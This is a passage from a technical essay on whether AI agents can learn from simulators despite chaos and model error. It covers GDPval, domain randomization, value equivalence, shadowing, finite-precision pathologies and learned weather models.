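This counts against training an agent in a simulator, freezing its policy and then using it for years. The simulator is also much smaller than the world, and its builders chose what to omit. But the hypothesis does not show that the omissions matter for a given task. Some researchers who accept this picture still want better simulators. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) criticizes existing artificial environments for changing in unnatural ways and for failing to capture a small agent's position in a much bigger world, and it proposes two criteria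 for designing better ones. An agent could practise continual learning in such a simulator and keep learning after leaving it.

### What would remain without chaos

One argument for this view depends on chaos, in which small errors grow rapidly. learnycurve says that making a simulation of a chaotic system linearly more precise takes exponentially more computing, but hopes that developers will pay for it anyway, as they did when they scaled up language models. However, in a chaotic system the exponential relation is between precision and the length of the forecast. Longer forecasts need exponentially more precision, as with Heninger's pinball, and extra computing cannot replace measurement.

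Barak and Edelman's argument would also weaken. They don't claim that companies and countries meet every formal requirement for chaos, but they call sensitivity to initial conditions crucial. Random events could still make the distant future unpredictable. More intelligence can also bring smaller and smaller gains for reasons unrelated to prediction, which Körding and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation" in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. They give the example of a baseball batter, who would still miss balls that were too fast or out of reach however intelligent he became.

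Nearly all of Lee's case would hold without chaos. The Chinese planners would still not know about the missile, and the engineers would still forget the checklist. Simulating millions of soldiers and civilians would still be expensive because there are so many of them. Suppose an agent learns to negotiate office leases with simulated landlords who always accept 10 per cent below the asking price. A real landlord with another tenant waiting turns the offer down, and the agent loses the lease. The agent fails because the simulator left out competing tenants, not because the negotiation is chaotic.

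Chaos makes such problems worse by amplifying model error. But because Lee's view rests mainly on practical grounds, progress could weaken it more easily. Companies can collect more data, discover missing mechanisms by testing on real equipment, and buy more computers. Lee says robotics companies can pay people to operate robots remotely and record the results, or deploy imperfect robots and let them learn on the job. He expects this to be possible, but much slower and more expensive than simulation.

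### Rehearsing office work with documents

Progress may come fastest in office work. Much of that work is reading some documents and producing another, and a training environment can supply the documents to be read. If the task needs a manager or a client, a language model can play the part.

The main evidence for this reply is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model, at least as good in 47.6 per cent of cases. Lee reports that about a year later the best models scored more than 85 per cent. If the grading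 stayed comparable, experts now prefer the professional's work less than 15 per cent of the time.

This is a large gain on work with no exact rules, and it counts against the claim that AI can improve quickly only at games, code and proofs. Lee still doubts that agents will overrun finance, law or architecture in 2027 the way he says they overran software engineering in 2026, because these jobs involve people and a wider world that a document does not contain.

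The benchmark's design supports him. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people, on extensive unwritten knowledge or on a company's proprietary software. Each prompt contains the full context and the model gets one attempt, whereas real workers often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers supplied less context, the models did worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that the benchmark also omits meetings, industry gossip over lunch and slowly winning a client's trust. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls it fundamentally flawed to rely on benchmarks like this one to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

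The same difficulty may exist within software companies. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that real software work is far messier than benchmarks suggest, and that AI can manage only much shorter stretches of it. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that a machine can mark as success or failure, which favour clear-cut tasks. If Naam is right, Lee distinguishes too sharply between programming and other professions, since programmers also have to work out what their colleagues want.

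The economist Robin Hanson offers a competing explanation for the uneven progress. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he finds it plausible that mathematics and coding advanced faster because their results are easier to verify. Tasks that are easy to reproduce on a computer are usually easy to verify too, but hammering is an exception. Anyone can see whether a nail has gone in, yet robots still struggled to learn the task in simulation. GDPval's documents are easy to reproduce but hard to grade. Experts needed over an hour for each comparison and agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. The rapid gains on GDPval suggest that ease of reproduction matters in its own right, although developers may also have found ways to score such work automatically. OpenAI's experimental grader already agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

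Simulated colleagues could supply some of what GDPval leaves out. An agent could learn to ask a vague manager for the deadline, or to explain a delay to an irritated client, and companies have plenty of old emails to build these characters from. They have much less evidence about what would have happened if someone had handled a client differently. A client who switches to a competitor two years later may leave no record of the reason, so a simulator built from the emails could reward the behaviour that drove the client away.

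## The view that a simulation can be useful without predicting the future

Pilots practise engine failures in flight simulators, although no simulator can predict which failures a particular pilot will face. The practice helps because the simulated aircraft responds to the controls much as a real one would. Supporters of the third view, many of them roboticists and reinforcement-learning researchers, think the same applies to AI agents. An agent needs to learn the right responses, and it can learn them from simulated events that will never happen. On this view, decision accuracy is what matters, and an agent can often have it without trajectory accuracy.

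Proponents of this view accept that every simulator is wrong somewhere. Some of their methods stop the agent from relying on the parts that are wrong, and others leave out whatever the agent doesn't need to predict.

### Minimal simulations

Nick Jakobi, then at the University of Sussex, developed an early version of this idea for robots. Jakobi (1997) points out in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* that nobody can build a perfect copy of the universe, so a simulator models a few features of the robot's world and fills the gaps with made-up ones. He argued that a controller, the program that drives the robot, will work in reality if it relies only on the modelled features and can tolerate small errors in them.

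To get such controllers, Jakobi varied the made-up features greatly from one trial to the next and the modelled features only slightly. A controller that relied on a made-up feature then did well in some trials and badly in others. The controllers were small neural networks. He evolved them by scoring each over several trials and recombining the best, so the unreliable ones tended to die out.

The simulation has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added more noise to the simulation than the real robot experienced, but the extra noise was present in every trial. Evolution produced controllers that used this noise, and they failed on the real robot.

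One of Jakobi's tests used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side as the robot drove up the stem, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. His program simulated two straight corridors instead of a T-shaped maze. It ran the simulated robot along the first corridor, then turned it through 90 degrees and put it down in the middle of the second, facing the wall.

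This is wrong in one respect, because a real junction has an opening behind the robot, where it came in, and the simulated one had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall uninformative by setting them as high as possible in some trials and low or random in others. He also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 cm and made the robot drift slightly to one side by a different amount in each trial.

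The simulation took about 300 lines of code. Breeding a good controller took around four hours, which Jakobi compares with 17 months of continuous trials on a real robot. The controller chose the correct turning in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In a harder test, closer to the problem of unpredictable environments, a robot with a camera had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different frequencies. Jakobi noticed that a point on the dark walls almost always had a brightness between 0 and 13, and a point on either shape a brightness of 14 or 15. His simulator kept to those ranges but varied how it generated values within them from trial to trial, without trying to predict the real lighting. The resulting controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials.

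Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80 per cent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The comparison is not quite fair, because Jakobi also used a different kind of network. He had switched after repeated runs with the original kind failed to produce a reliable controller in his simulator. This suggests that the method fails when the simulation varies too much for any controller to learn to cope with it.

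### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies a similar idea to modern neural networks. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 cm.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction and the height of the table. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

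J(π) = E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σₜ rₜ ] ]

Here μ is one full set of simulator parameters, ρ is the probability distribution the program draws it from, τ is a rollout under μ, and rₜ is the reward at step t. To estimate J, the program draws many values of μ, runs the policy under each, adds up the rewards from each run, and averages the totals.

Suppose the pinball team doesn't know how strong the real machine's flipper is. It might be weak, medium or strong, and the team gives each possibility a probability of one third. A fast shot timed for a medium flipper scores 100 points on that flipper and 10 on the others. A slow, safe shot scores 60 on any of them. The fast shot's expected score is (10 + 100 + 10)/3 = 40, so the trained system takes the slow one. If the real flipper turns out to be medium, the system scores 40 points less per shot than it could have.

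Now suppose the team measures the flipper roughly and raises the probability of "medium" to 90 per cent. The fast shot's expected score rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, so training now leads to that shot. Engineers who use robust control, which guards against the worst case, would still prefer the slow shot because its worst score is 60 rather than 10. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a standard control problem with simple linear dynamics. They found that robust control can be too cautious but does better when engineers have little data about the system.

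According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the standard robot, and it can learn the wrong behavior from implausible combinations of parameters. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that narrow randomization often improved performance in environments close to the standard one, but broader randomization could reduce the gains. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

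A policy can also fail when the randomized range includes the real system, because high average performance can hide failure in an unlikely case. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) claims that a policy will be able to perform in the real environment if the range includes that environment's true parameters. But the team that thinks its flipper is probably medium included "strong" in its range, and its fast shot still scores only 10 if the flipper is strong.

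An agent with a memory can avoid part of this trade-off. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory so that it could infer the physics from how the arm and puck had responded. Suppose randomization has taught the pinball agent to play one slow shot, judge the flipper's strength from how fast the ball leaves it, and then use the fast shot that suits that strength. The slow shot scores 60 points and each matching fast shot scores 100, so ten shots score 60 + 9 × 100 = 960, compared with 600 for playing the slow shot every time.

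Developers can also widen the range gradually. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a program that automatically generated increasingly difficult variations. A real robot hand trained this way solved the cube.

### Predicting only what affects reward

Randomization still requires a full simulator, which computes every bounce of the ball off the disks. The agent could make many decisions without most of this detail. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out what a model must get right if an agent uses it only to estimate how much reward its choices will bring.

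Reinforcement-learning programs often make that estimate with an equation called the Bellman update. Let v(s) be a guess at how much future reward an agent can expect from state s. For a policy π, the update replaces the guess with

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update brings v closer and closer to the policy's true value. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if both models produce the same updates for all of them.

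In pinball, such a model can leave out the ball's unpredictable path through the disks. Suppose a ramp shot always scores 500 points and returns the ball to the flipper, while a shot into the disks scores 300 on average and the ball then drains half the time. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 per shot, so that later points count for less. An agent that always plays the ramp can expect 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000 discounted points. If it plays one shot into the disks and then returns to the ramp, it can expect 300 + 0.9 × ½ × 5,000 = 2,550. The average points and the chance of draining are therefore enough to show that the ramp is better.

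Training may not require a model that predicts how the environment will behave, and an accurate model of everything may even be the wrong goal. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the available models are too simple to capture the whole environment, the one that best fits all the observed changes may get the values wrong, even though another model of the same kind would get them exactly right. A modeller who aims for the best overall fit can use up the model's limited capacity on details that don't affect the score.

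Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari video games without being given their rules. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves but was not trained to reproduce the board or the screen. Its success shows that an agent can plan without predicting everything. But MuZero learned its model by playing the actual games, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without experience of the real environment.

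Keeping the model small also depends on having a narrow purpose. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models satisfy the definition, until only a perfect model remains. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, this happens once the set contains as many suitably independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are states. If the pinball team adds a bonus for hitting the disks in a certain order, its three-number model can no longer compare the shots. Many environments therefore allow a compact model of one task but not a simulator that works for every task.

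### Predicting abstractions

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a world model learning from video should not have to predict every detail of what comes next, because many details are unpredictable and irrelevant. He proposes one network that turns each observation into an abstract representation and another that predicts the next representation from the current one. A driving model built this way could represent the positions and speeds of nearby cars and ignore the movement of leaves on roadside trees.

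If the first network gives every scene the same representation, the second can predict it perfectly, but the representation contains no information about the scene. To prevent this during training, LeCun adds a requirement that representations keep as much information as possible about what they describe.

LeCun's network tends to discard what it cannot predict, whereas a value-equivalent model discards what does not affect reward, so the two can drop different details. The ball's direction after several bounces is unpredictable, but it determines whether the ball drains. An abstract model that left out the risk of draining along with the direction would make the disks look safe. The model needs to represent the chance of a bad outcome, even if it cannot predict the outcome.

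### Skilled players and an argument that proves too much

Readers online objected that Heninger's pinball analysis confused prediction with control. He had written that without knowing what will happen, one cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. His critics replied that professional pinball players do so. The 12-bounce calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, but a player acts throughout the game. Each time the player traps the ball on a flipper, the accumulated error no longer matters, and the next shot starts from a position the player can see.

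Heninger had described how professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board, and called the result "a pretty boring game". His critics took this as a concession, since players who want points have no reason to care whether the game is interesting. One critic gave the extreme example of an agent choosing between an action that leads into complete chaos and one that earns the highest possible reward. The agent will learn to take the reward every time without needing a model of the chaos.

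The critics are right about the sentence they attack, but Heninger's narrower claim still holds. Nobody can plan a shot that depends on the twentieth bounce, and a pinball machine where players could score only by sending the ball into the disks would leave much less room for skill. How far a chaotic environment limits an agent therefore depends on whether it offers a predictable way to succeed, as a ramp does in pinball, and on whether the agent can act often enough to keep errors small.

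Another objection is that the argument from chaos would rule out capable people as well as superintelligent machines. In simplified form, the argument is that achieving goals requires prediction, that chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and that a superintelligent machine is therefore impossible. Neither premise is specific to machines, so the same reasoning would apply to people. But people run farms and airlines despite unpredictable weather, so at least one premise must be too strong.

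The same objection applies to simulated training. If a simulator had to follow the real future before anyone could learn from it, pilots could not learn from flight simulators. However, the objection does not refute Heninger and Johnson's more careful claim that chaos sets an upper limit on some skills. Showing that these limits hardly matter would require knowing how much predictable structure people have not yet exploited. The critics see no good reason to assume that little is left, which is fair, but they have not measured it either.

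### Someone has to know what matters

These methods are difficult to use. Jakobi said that the hardest part of his was identifying the made-up features, which can be subtle. If a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13, a programmer might make the simulated one always return 7, without noticing that a controller could come to rely on that value. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) also relies on the programmer to separate features. Its mathematics assumes that each image comes from relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, and that the programmer can control them separately.

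Domain randomization also depends on prior knowledge of the real system. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that developers usually start by building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it, so that the random variations around it will include the real one. Developers can only vary parameters the simulator has. If it has no equation for wear in a robot's joints, for example, changing mass and friction will not produce that wear.

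In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training simulator lacks a mechanism. They trained policies for a humanoid robot with randomized mass, friction, damping and other parameters, then tested them in a second simulator that added a spring to each joint. The robot was supposed to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Without the springs, the randomized policies averaged 0.42 metres per second. With them, two of the three collapsed and the third made no progress. Cha and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their randomized policies walked at only about half the intended speed even without the springs. A better-tuned version might therefore have coped better, although the training had no way to prepare the policies for springs.

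Their own method randomizes the effects of unknown mechanisms instead of the mechanisms themselves. At the start of each rollout, which lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, the program creates a new neural network with random weights. The network pushes on the robot's joints in response to the robot's movement. Nobody has to anticipate springs, because a spring also pushes on the joints, and some of the random networks may push in a similar way. With the springs, policies trained this way averaged 0.36 metres per second, which is less than half the intended speed, but the robot kept walking.

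This works because an unknown mechanism in a robot's body can affect its walking in only a few ways, and the programmer can list them. Unknown factors can affect a business negotiation in many more ways. The office-lease simulation could make landlords turn down good offers at random, and an agent might learn to keep a second building in reserve without ever meeting a rival tenant. But it would not learn to ask whether anyone else wanted the office, because the answer would never have made a difference in the simulation.

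## Whether long-run statistics can be right when prediction fails

A simulator that can no longer predict a system's exact path may still get its long-run statistics right, and for many training methods that would be enough. Averages over many runs are often right even though every individual run goes wrong after the predictability horizon, and mathematicians can explain only part of why.

### What two different runs have in common

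Lorenz's best-known model describes a layer of air heated from below. It has three variables, one for how fast the air circulates and two for differences in temperature:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, ran this system twice from the same starting point for 50 units of time, changing only the error allowed at each step, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. One run finished at about (2.0, 3.7, 10.0) and the other at about (−3.4, −5.4, 17.8). The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so an error of 10⁻⁹ grows to size 1 in roughly ln(10⁹)/0.9 ≈ 23 units, and by 50 the positions of the two runs are unrelated. Yet when Corless plotted the runs, both showed the same two looping wings.

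The picture shows how much time the system spends in each region. For a region A, let μ(A) be the fraction of a very long run that the system spends there. Mathematicians call μ an invariant measure, because a cloud of states that starts out distributed this way keeps the same distribution as the equations move it along. If u is the state (x, y, z) and J is some quantity that depends on it, then for almost every starting point

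(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ J(u(t)) dt → ∫ J(u) dμ(u) as T → ∞

The left side is an average over time along one run. The right side is an average over all states, weighted by μ.

*On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (Chandramoorthy and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with about a billion starting points in a small box. After 50 units of time, the points had spread over the wings and showed no trace of the box. Their distribution matched that of a single run lasting 100,000 units.

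Climate can be modelled beyond the two-week horizon for weather because a climate projection only has to estimate μ. Raising the 28 in the second equation to 29, which represents stronger heating, raises the long-run average of z by about 1, even though nobody can predict the individual loops. The real climate is harder to model because greenhouse gases keep changing the heating and the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust. Climate modellers therefore have to estimate a distribution that changes over time.

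### A true path close to the computed one

None of this shows that a computer gets μ right. Corless begins his explanation by observing that each computed run exactly solves a slightly disturbed version of the equations. He measured the disturbance by substituting each computed run into the Lorenz equations and calculating what was left over. It never exceeded 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the first run or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. If small disturbances barely change the long-run statistics, both runs will have nearly the right statistics.

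Corless argues that the statistics of any useful model must be insensitive to small disturbances, since every model leaves out small forces, such as lorries driving past the laboratory. That is a good reason to trust models that have already proved useful, but it doesn't show whether a new simulator will be useful. He calls it an open problem why long-run statistics are usually correct.

Another defence of simulation uses shadowing. A true path of the model shadows a computed path if it stays close to it throughout. The true path usually starts from a slightly different state, chosen so that the two don't drift apart. In *Do Numerical Orbits of Chaotic Dynamical Processes Represent True Orbits?* (1987), Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi proved that a true path stays within 10⁻⁸ of a computed run of ten million steps of a simple one-variable system. A true path from the same starting state would have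 separated from the computed one after about 50 steps, because of rounding errors that double at each step.

Shadowing can also fail. Sauer, Grebogi and Yorke studied systems in which errors in some direction grow in one region and shrink in another, in *How Long Do Numerical Chaotic Solutions Remain Valid?* (1997). An adjustment that keeps the true path close to the computed one in the first region can stop working in the next, so the shadow lasts only a finite time. According to Chandramoorthy and Wang, the Lorenz system has only finite-time shadows except at rare parameter settings.

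A more awkward problem is that a shadow can last forever and still be unrepresentative. Chandramoorthy and Wang show this with the tent map, which moves a number x between 0 and 2 to 2x if x is below 1, and to 4 − 2x otherwise. Its graph is a tent with its peak at 1, and a typical path spreads its time evenly between 0 and 2. Suppose a faulty simulator puts the peak at 1.1. A typical simulated path also spreads its time evenly, so it is left of 1.1 for 55 per cent of the time. The true path that shadows it must be left of 1 exactly when the simulated path is left of 1.1. The shadow therefore spends 55 per cent of its time left of 1, compared with 50 per cent for a typical true path.

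The tilted map shows that one argument for trusting simulations fails, but it doesn't support Chandramoorthy and Wang's conclusion that nobody can trust long-run averages from simulations of chaos, even if the physics is perfect. Only the shadow's statistics are wrong. The map's own statistics are exactly right, because its paths spread evenly just as the true ones do.

In their last and more worrying example, they add ripples to the tent map so small that the two graphs look identical, yet the long-run distribution changes from smooth to jagged. The ripples hardly alter the map's height, but in the version they plot, the slopes are wrong by about 10 per cent however small and numerous the ripples are. The slope determines how fast nearby paths separate, so a simulator can be almost perfect at every step and still get the long-run distribution of its states wrong. Much of the jaggedness is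 at fine scales, so a user who wants only coarse averages might notice less of it.

The size of the error also depends on which statistic is needed. Chandramoorthy and Wang found a repeating loop in the Lorenz system along which z averages 23.05, compared with 23.67 on a typical path. But for a quantity that is sizeable only when z comes close to zero, which is rare, the loop's average was too small by a factor of about 10²⁹. An agent's designers often care most about rare events like these.

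### Running out of digits

The doubling map is a chaotic system that a computer gets completely wrong. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. Starting from 0.1011 (11/16), the map gives 0.011 (3/8), then 0.11 (3/4), then 0.1 (1/2), then 0.

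A number picked truly at random has endless digits with no pattern, so new digits keep arriving and x visits the whole interval evenly, with an average of 1/2. A computer working in double precision, the usual standard for scientific work, keeps 53 significant binary digits. A starting value between 1/2 and 1 therefore reaches zero after at most 53 steps and stays there. Smaller values take a few more steps, but the computed long-run average is 0 in both cases.

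Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) point out in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* that the computer rounds only the starting value and calculates every later step exactly. The computed path is therefore a true path of the map and shadows itself perfectly, but it starts at one of the exceptional numbers whose digits run out. Each extra digit of precision delays the collapse by one step. Adding a random digit at the right-hand end after every doubling would prevent the collapse, because the digits would then be as patternless as those of a typical number.

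Multiplying by 2 gives an obviously wrong answer of zero, so Boghosian and colleagues looked for less obvious errors by multiplying by other numbers, β. They followed each of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 (single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits) to see where it ends up. Because the computer has finitely many numbers, every path eventually repeats. For β = 3/2 there were only ten repeating cycles, the longest of 11,050 steps. The exact invariant measure of these maps is known, so they could compare the averages of x, x², and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ with the exact values. The largest errors were about 2.5 per cent for β = 5/4, 7.5 per cent for 3/2 and 14 per cent for 4/3. In its announcement, the University of Amsterdam (2019) reported errors of up to 15 per cent.

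Results from Coveney's team suggest that higher precision would reduce the errors for values of β like these, although he told Physics World, in *Computational ‘pathology’ could hamper climate and fusion simulations*, that even quadruple precision would make no difference. The team tested only single precision, but among the fractional values of β, the errors were smallest where the longest cycle was longest. Corless reports that the longest cycle grows roughly as the square root of the number of available values, which gives about 30,000 steps for a billion values and about two billion for the 5 × 10¹⁸ double-precision numbers between 0 and 1. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycles in double precision as typically negligible because they are so long.

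Extra variables help too, because each one multiplies the number of possible states. *Periodicity of chaotic trajectories in realizations of finite computer precisions* reports that linking a few chaotic units makes the cycles too long to reach in practice. But Boghosian and colleagues think a more complex system will probably have worse faults than a simple one. They give no example, and *When Chaos Meets Computers*, an earlier analysis of the doubling and tent maps, warns that its own results do not carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

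### Fewer digits and longer runs

Trends in computer hardware make the problem harder to ignore. Chips designed for AI save time and energy by calculating with fewer digits, and developers often run simulators on the same chips. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, note that one recent change in NVIDIA hardware cut double-precision speed by about 97 per cent.

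One study tested four chaotic maps, including the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), at every precision from 1 to 24 binary digits. When two computed paths come close enough, rounding merges them, and they never separate again. After 100 steps in single precision, fewer than a million of the billion starting values were still in use. With the 11 digits of half precision, 125 values were still in use, and with 4 digits, only 2 were.

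Ah-Weng and Coveney measured the error as the average distance probability would have to move along the interval to turn the simulated distribution into the true one. They started with correctly distributed states and let the program run. The error in the running average passed 0.01 after 381 steps in single precision, 12 in half precision, and 2 with four digits. More digits did not always reduce the error. In the limit of an infinitely long run, it was about 0.016 with 23 digits and 0.097 with 24.

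Running for longer could also make the answer worse. In single precision, starting from evenly spread values, the average improved for 95 steps and then got worse. At its best, it was about 200 times more accurate than the average over an infinite run, which Boghosian and colleagues had studied. Ah-Weng and Coveney therefore recommend many short runs over one long one. Reinforcement learning often works this way already, with agents trained on many short episodes that each start fresh.

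These maps have only one variable and were chosen because their true statistics are known. Ah-Weng and Coveney acknowledge that reduced precision has worked well in weather and climate models, perhaps because those models have many more states. A developer can check for errors from reduced precision with little extra computation by repeating some runs at higher precision and comparing the statistics that matter for the task.

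### Slightly wrong rules

Even the size of a time step can change a simulator's rules. Corless used a fixed step to simulate a model of a star moving in a galaxy. The motion looked orderly with a step of 1.175, became chaotic at about 1.234, and was orderly again at about 1.266. The star's energy should have stayed at about 0.034, but it sometimes varied by twice that amount. This showed that the method had caused the chaos, but many errors in a simulator's rules produce no such sign.

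Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue that small errors of this kind can ruin probabilities as well as individual forecasts. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), they imagine a forecaster who predicts the number of fish in a pond. Let p be the population as a fraction of the largest possible one. The forecaster uses the logistic map:

p → 4p(1 − p)

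The true rule has a small extra term, and in compact form it is

p → 4p(1 − p) − 0.08p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. The forecaster is unsure of the fish count, so he spreads probability over a narrow range of starting values and runs them all forward. But errors in this map double at each step on average, so 0.005 grows to about 0.64 in seven more steps, and by the eighth step his probabilities are badly wrong. Anyone who used them to set betting odds would risk ruin. Frigg and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to climate projections that give detailed local probabilities decades ahead.

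Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016). They deny that we can learn much from the pond about climate science, where researchers use their models to answer different questions and have physical reasons to trust some of the answers. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas argue that no mathematical result shows the "hawkmoth effect", a name for extreme sensitivity to model error, to be common. The theorems cited for it allow any small change to the rules, including changes that no physicist would consider plausible, and they are mostly about the geometry of paths, not probabilities.

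In the pond example, the eight-step probabilities are wrong, but the long-run average population hardly changes. It is exactly 0.5 under the forecaster's rule and about 0.4975 under the true rule. The difference is small because, to a first approximation, the long-run average shifts by the average one-step error, 0.0025, and the knock-on effects in later steps cancel. A fishery could therefore safely use the wrong rule to estimate its average catch, but not to decide whether to open in week eight.

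The argument from Frigg and his co-authors is strongest for probabilities at a particular time, given a particular start, especially when there are no past cases to check them against. An example is a test of how often a robot falls in the seconds after a specified shove. Winsberg and his co-authors have their strongest case with broad averages in systems where physics limits how wrong the rules can be. Neither argument settles the matter for a given simulator, because the rippled tent map shows that tiny changes can sometimes spoil long-run statistics too. Developers can at least vary the rules within plausible limits and see whether the statistics they need change much.

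### Learning the rules from data

Learned simulators can have all these faults, plus some of their own. Ah-Weng and Coveney warn that a simulator trained on simulated data can also inherit the errors in that data's statistics.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural networks on 10,000 points from a run of the Lorenz system. The usual training method minimizes the difference between the network's predicted next state and the true one. By this standard the networks did well, and one had an average error below 5 per cent on new points. But when run for a long time, that network traced a shape unlike the Lorenz system's familiar two wings.

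They then penalized errors in the slopes as well. If F is the true one-step rule, F_nn the network's version, and dF the table of slopes showing how each output responds to a small change in each input, the new penalty at a point x is

‖F_nn(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖dF_nn(x) − dF(x)‖²

Here λ sets how much the slopes count, and is not the Lyapunov exponent. Park and colleagues compared the long-run averages of the state with the true ones for three kinds of network:

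| Network | Error in averages, usual training | Error in averages, slopes included |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 15.2 | 0.65 |
| Residual | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | 9.4 | 0.97 |

Adding the slopes to the training improved every network, though the residual network's averages were already fairly close without them. Even so, that network, like the others, was badly wrong about how fast some disturbances die away, and only training on the slopes corrected this.

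The reason is the same one that made the ripples a problem. A network can match the true rule closely at every training point but have the wrong slopes, and it then stretches and squeezes groups of nearby states by the wrong amounts. Park and colleagues prove that, for an idealized class of chaotic systems, a model gets the long-run statistics right if its values and slopes stay close to those of the true rule along the model's own path, and if the true paths that stay near that path are typical. They have to assume the second condition. When they trained networks on the rippled tent map, which violates that condition, the statistics were wrong even when training included the slopes.

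Their remedy requires training on slopes. A programmer can calculate these from a simulator's equations, but records of real weather or customers do not contain them. Park and colleagues say that estimating slopes takes a lot of computation for systems with many variables.

They also tried a network that learns to generate states with the right frequencies. It matched the distribution of the Lorenz system well but needed about a million samples. However, it treated a deterministic system as partly random, and disturbances in it died away at a rate of about 11.8, compared with the true rate of 14.5. A simulator can therefore show an agent the right mixture of situations and still respond wrongly when something disturbs the system.

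### Learned weather and climate

Tiny differences in the starting state also grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere, according to a study by Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023). This hardly affects present forecasts, because errors in weather measurements are still far larger than these differences. Selz and Craig suggest that artificially generated training data might teach the models to reproduce the faster growth.

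The fault matters more for probabilities, which forecasters estimate by running a model from many slightly different starts and counting the outcomes. If the starts differ only by tiny amounts, the runs of a model with this fault will stay similar for too long and make the forecast look more certain than it is.

It also weakens Vonich and Hakim's challenge to the two-week limit on weather prediction. If GraphCast, the model they used, also damps small errors, well-chosen initial conditions will stay useful for longer in the model than they would in the real atmosphere.

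A climate simulation can still be useful as its errors slowly grow, because only its statistics have to be right. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues describe NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines equations for large-scale air movements with a neural network for the rest. Given the observed sea temperatures, it tracked climate measures over several decades and produced tropical cyclones with realistic frequencies and paths. But it could not extrapolate to a substantially different climate.

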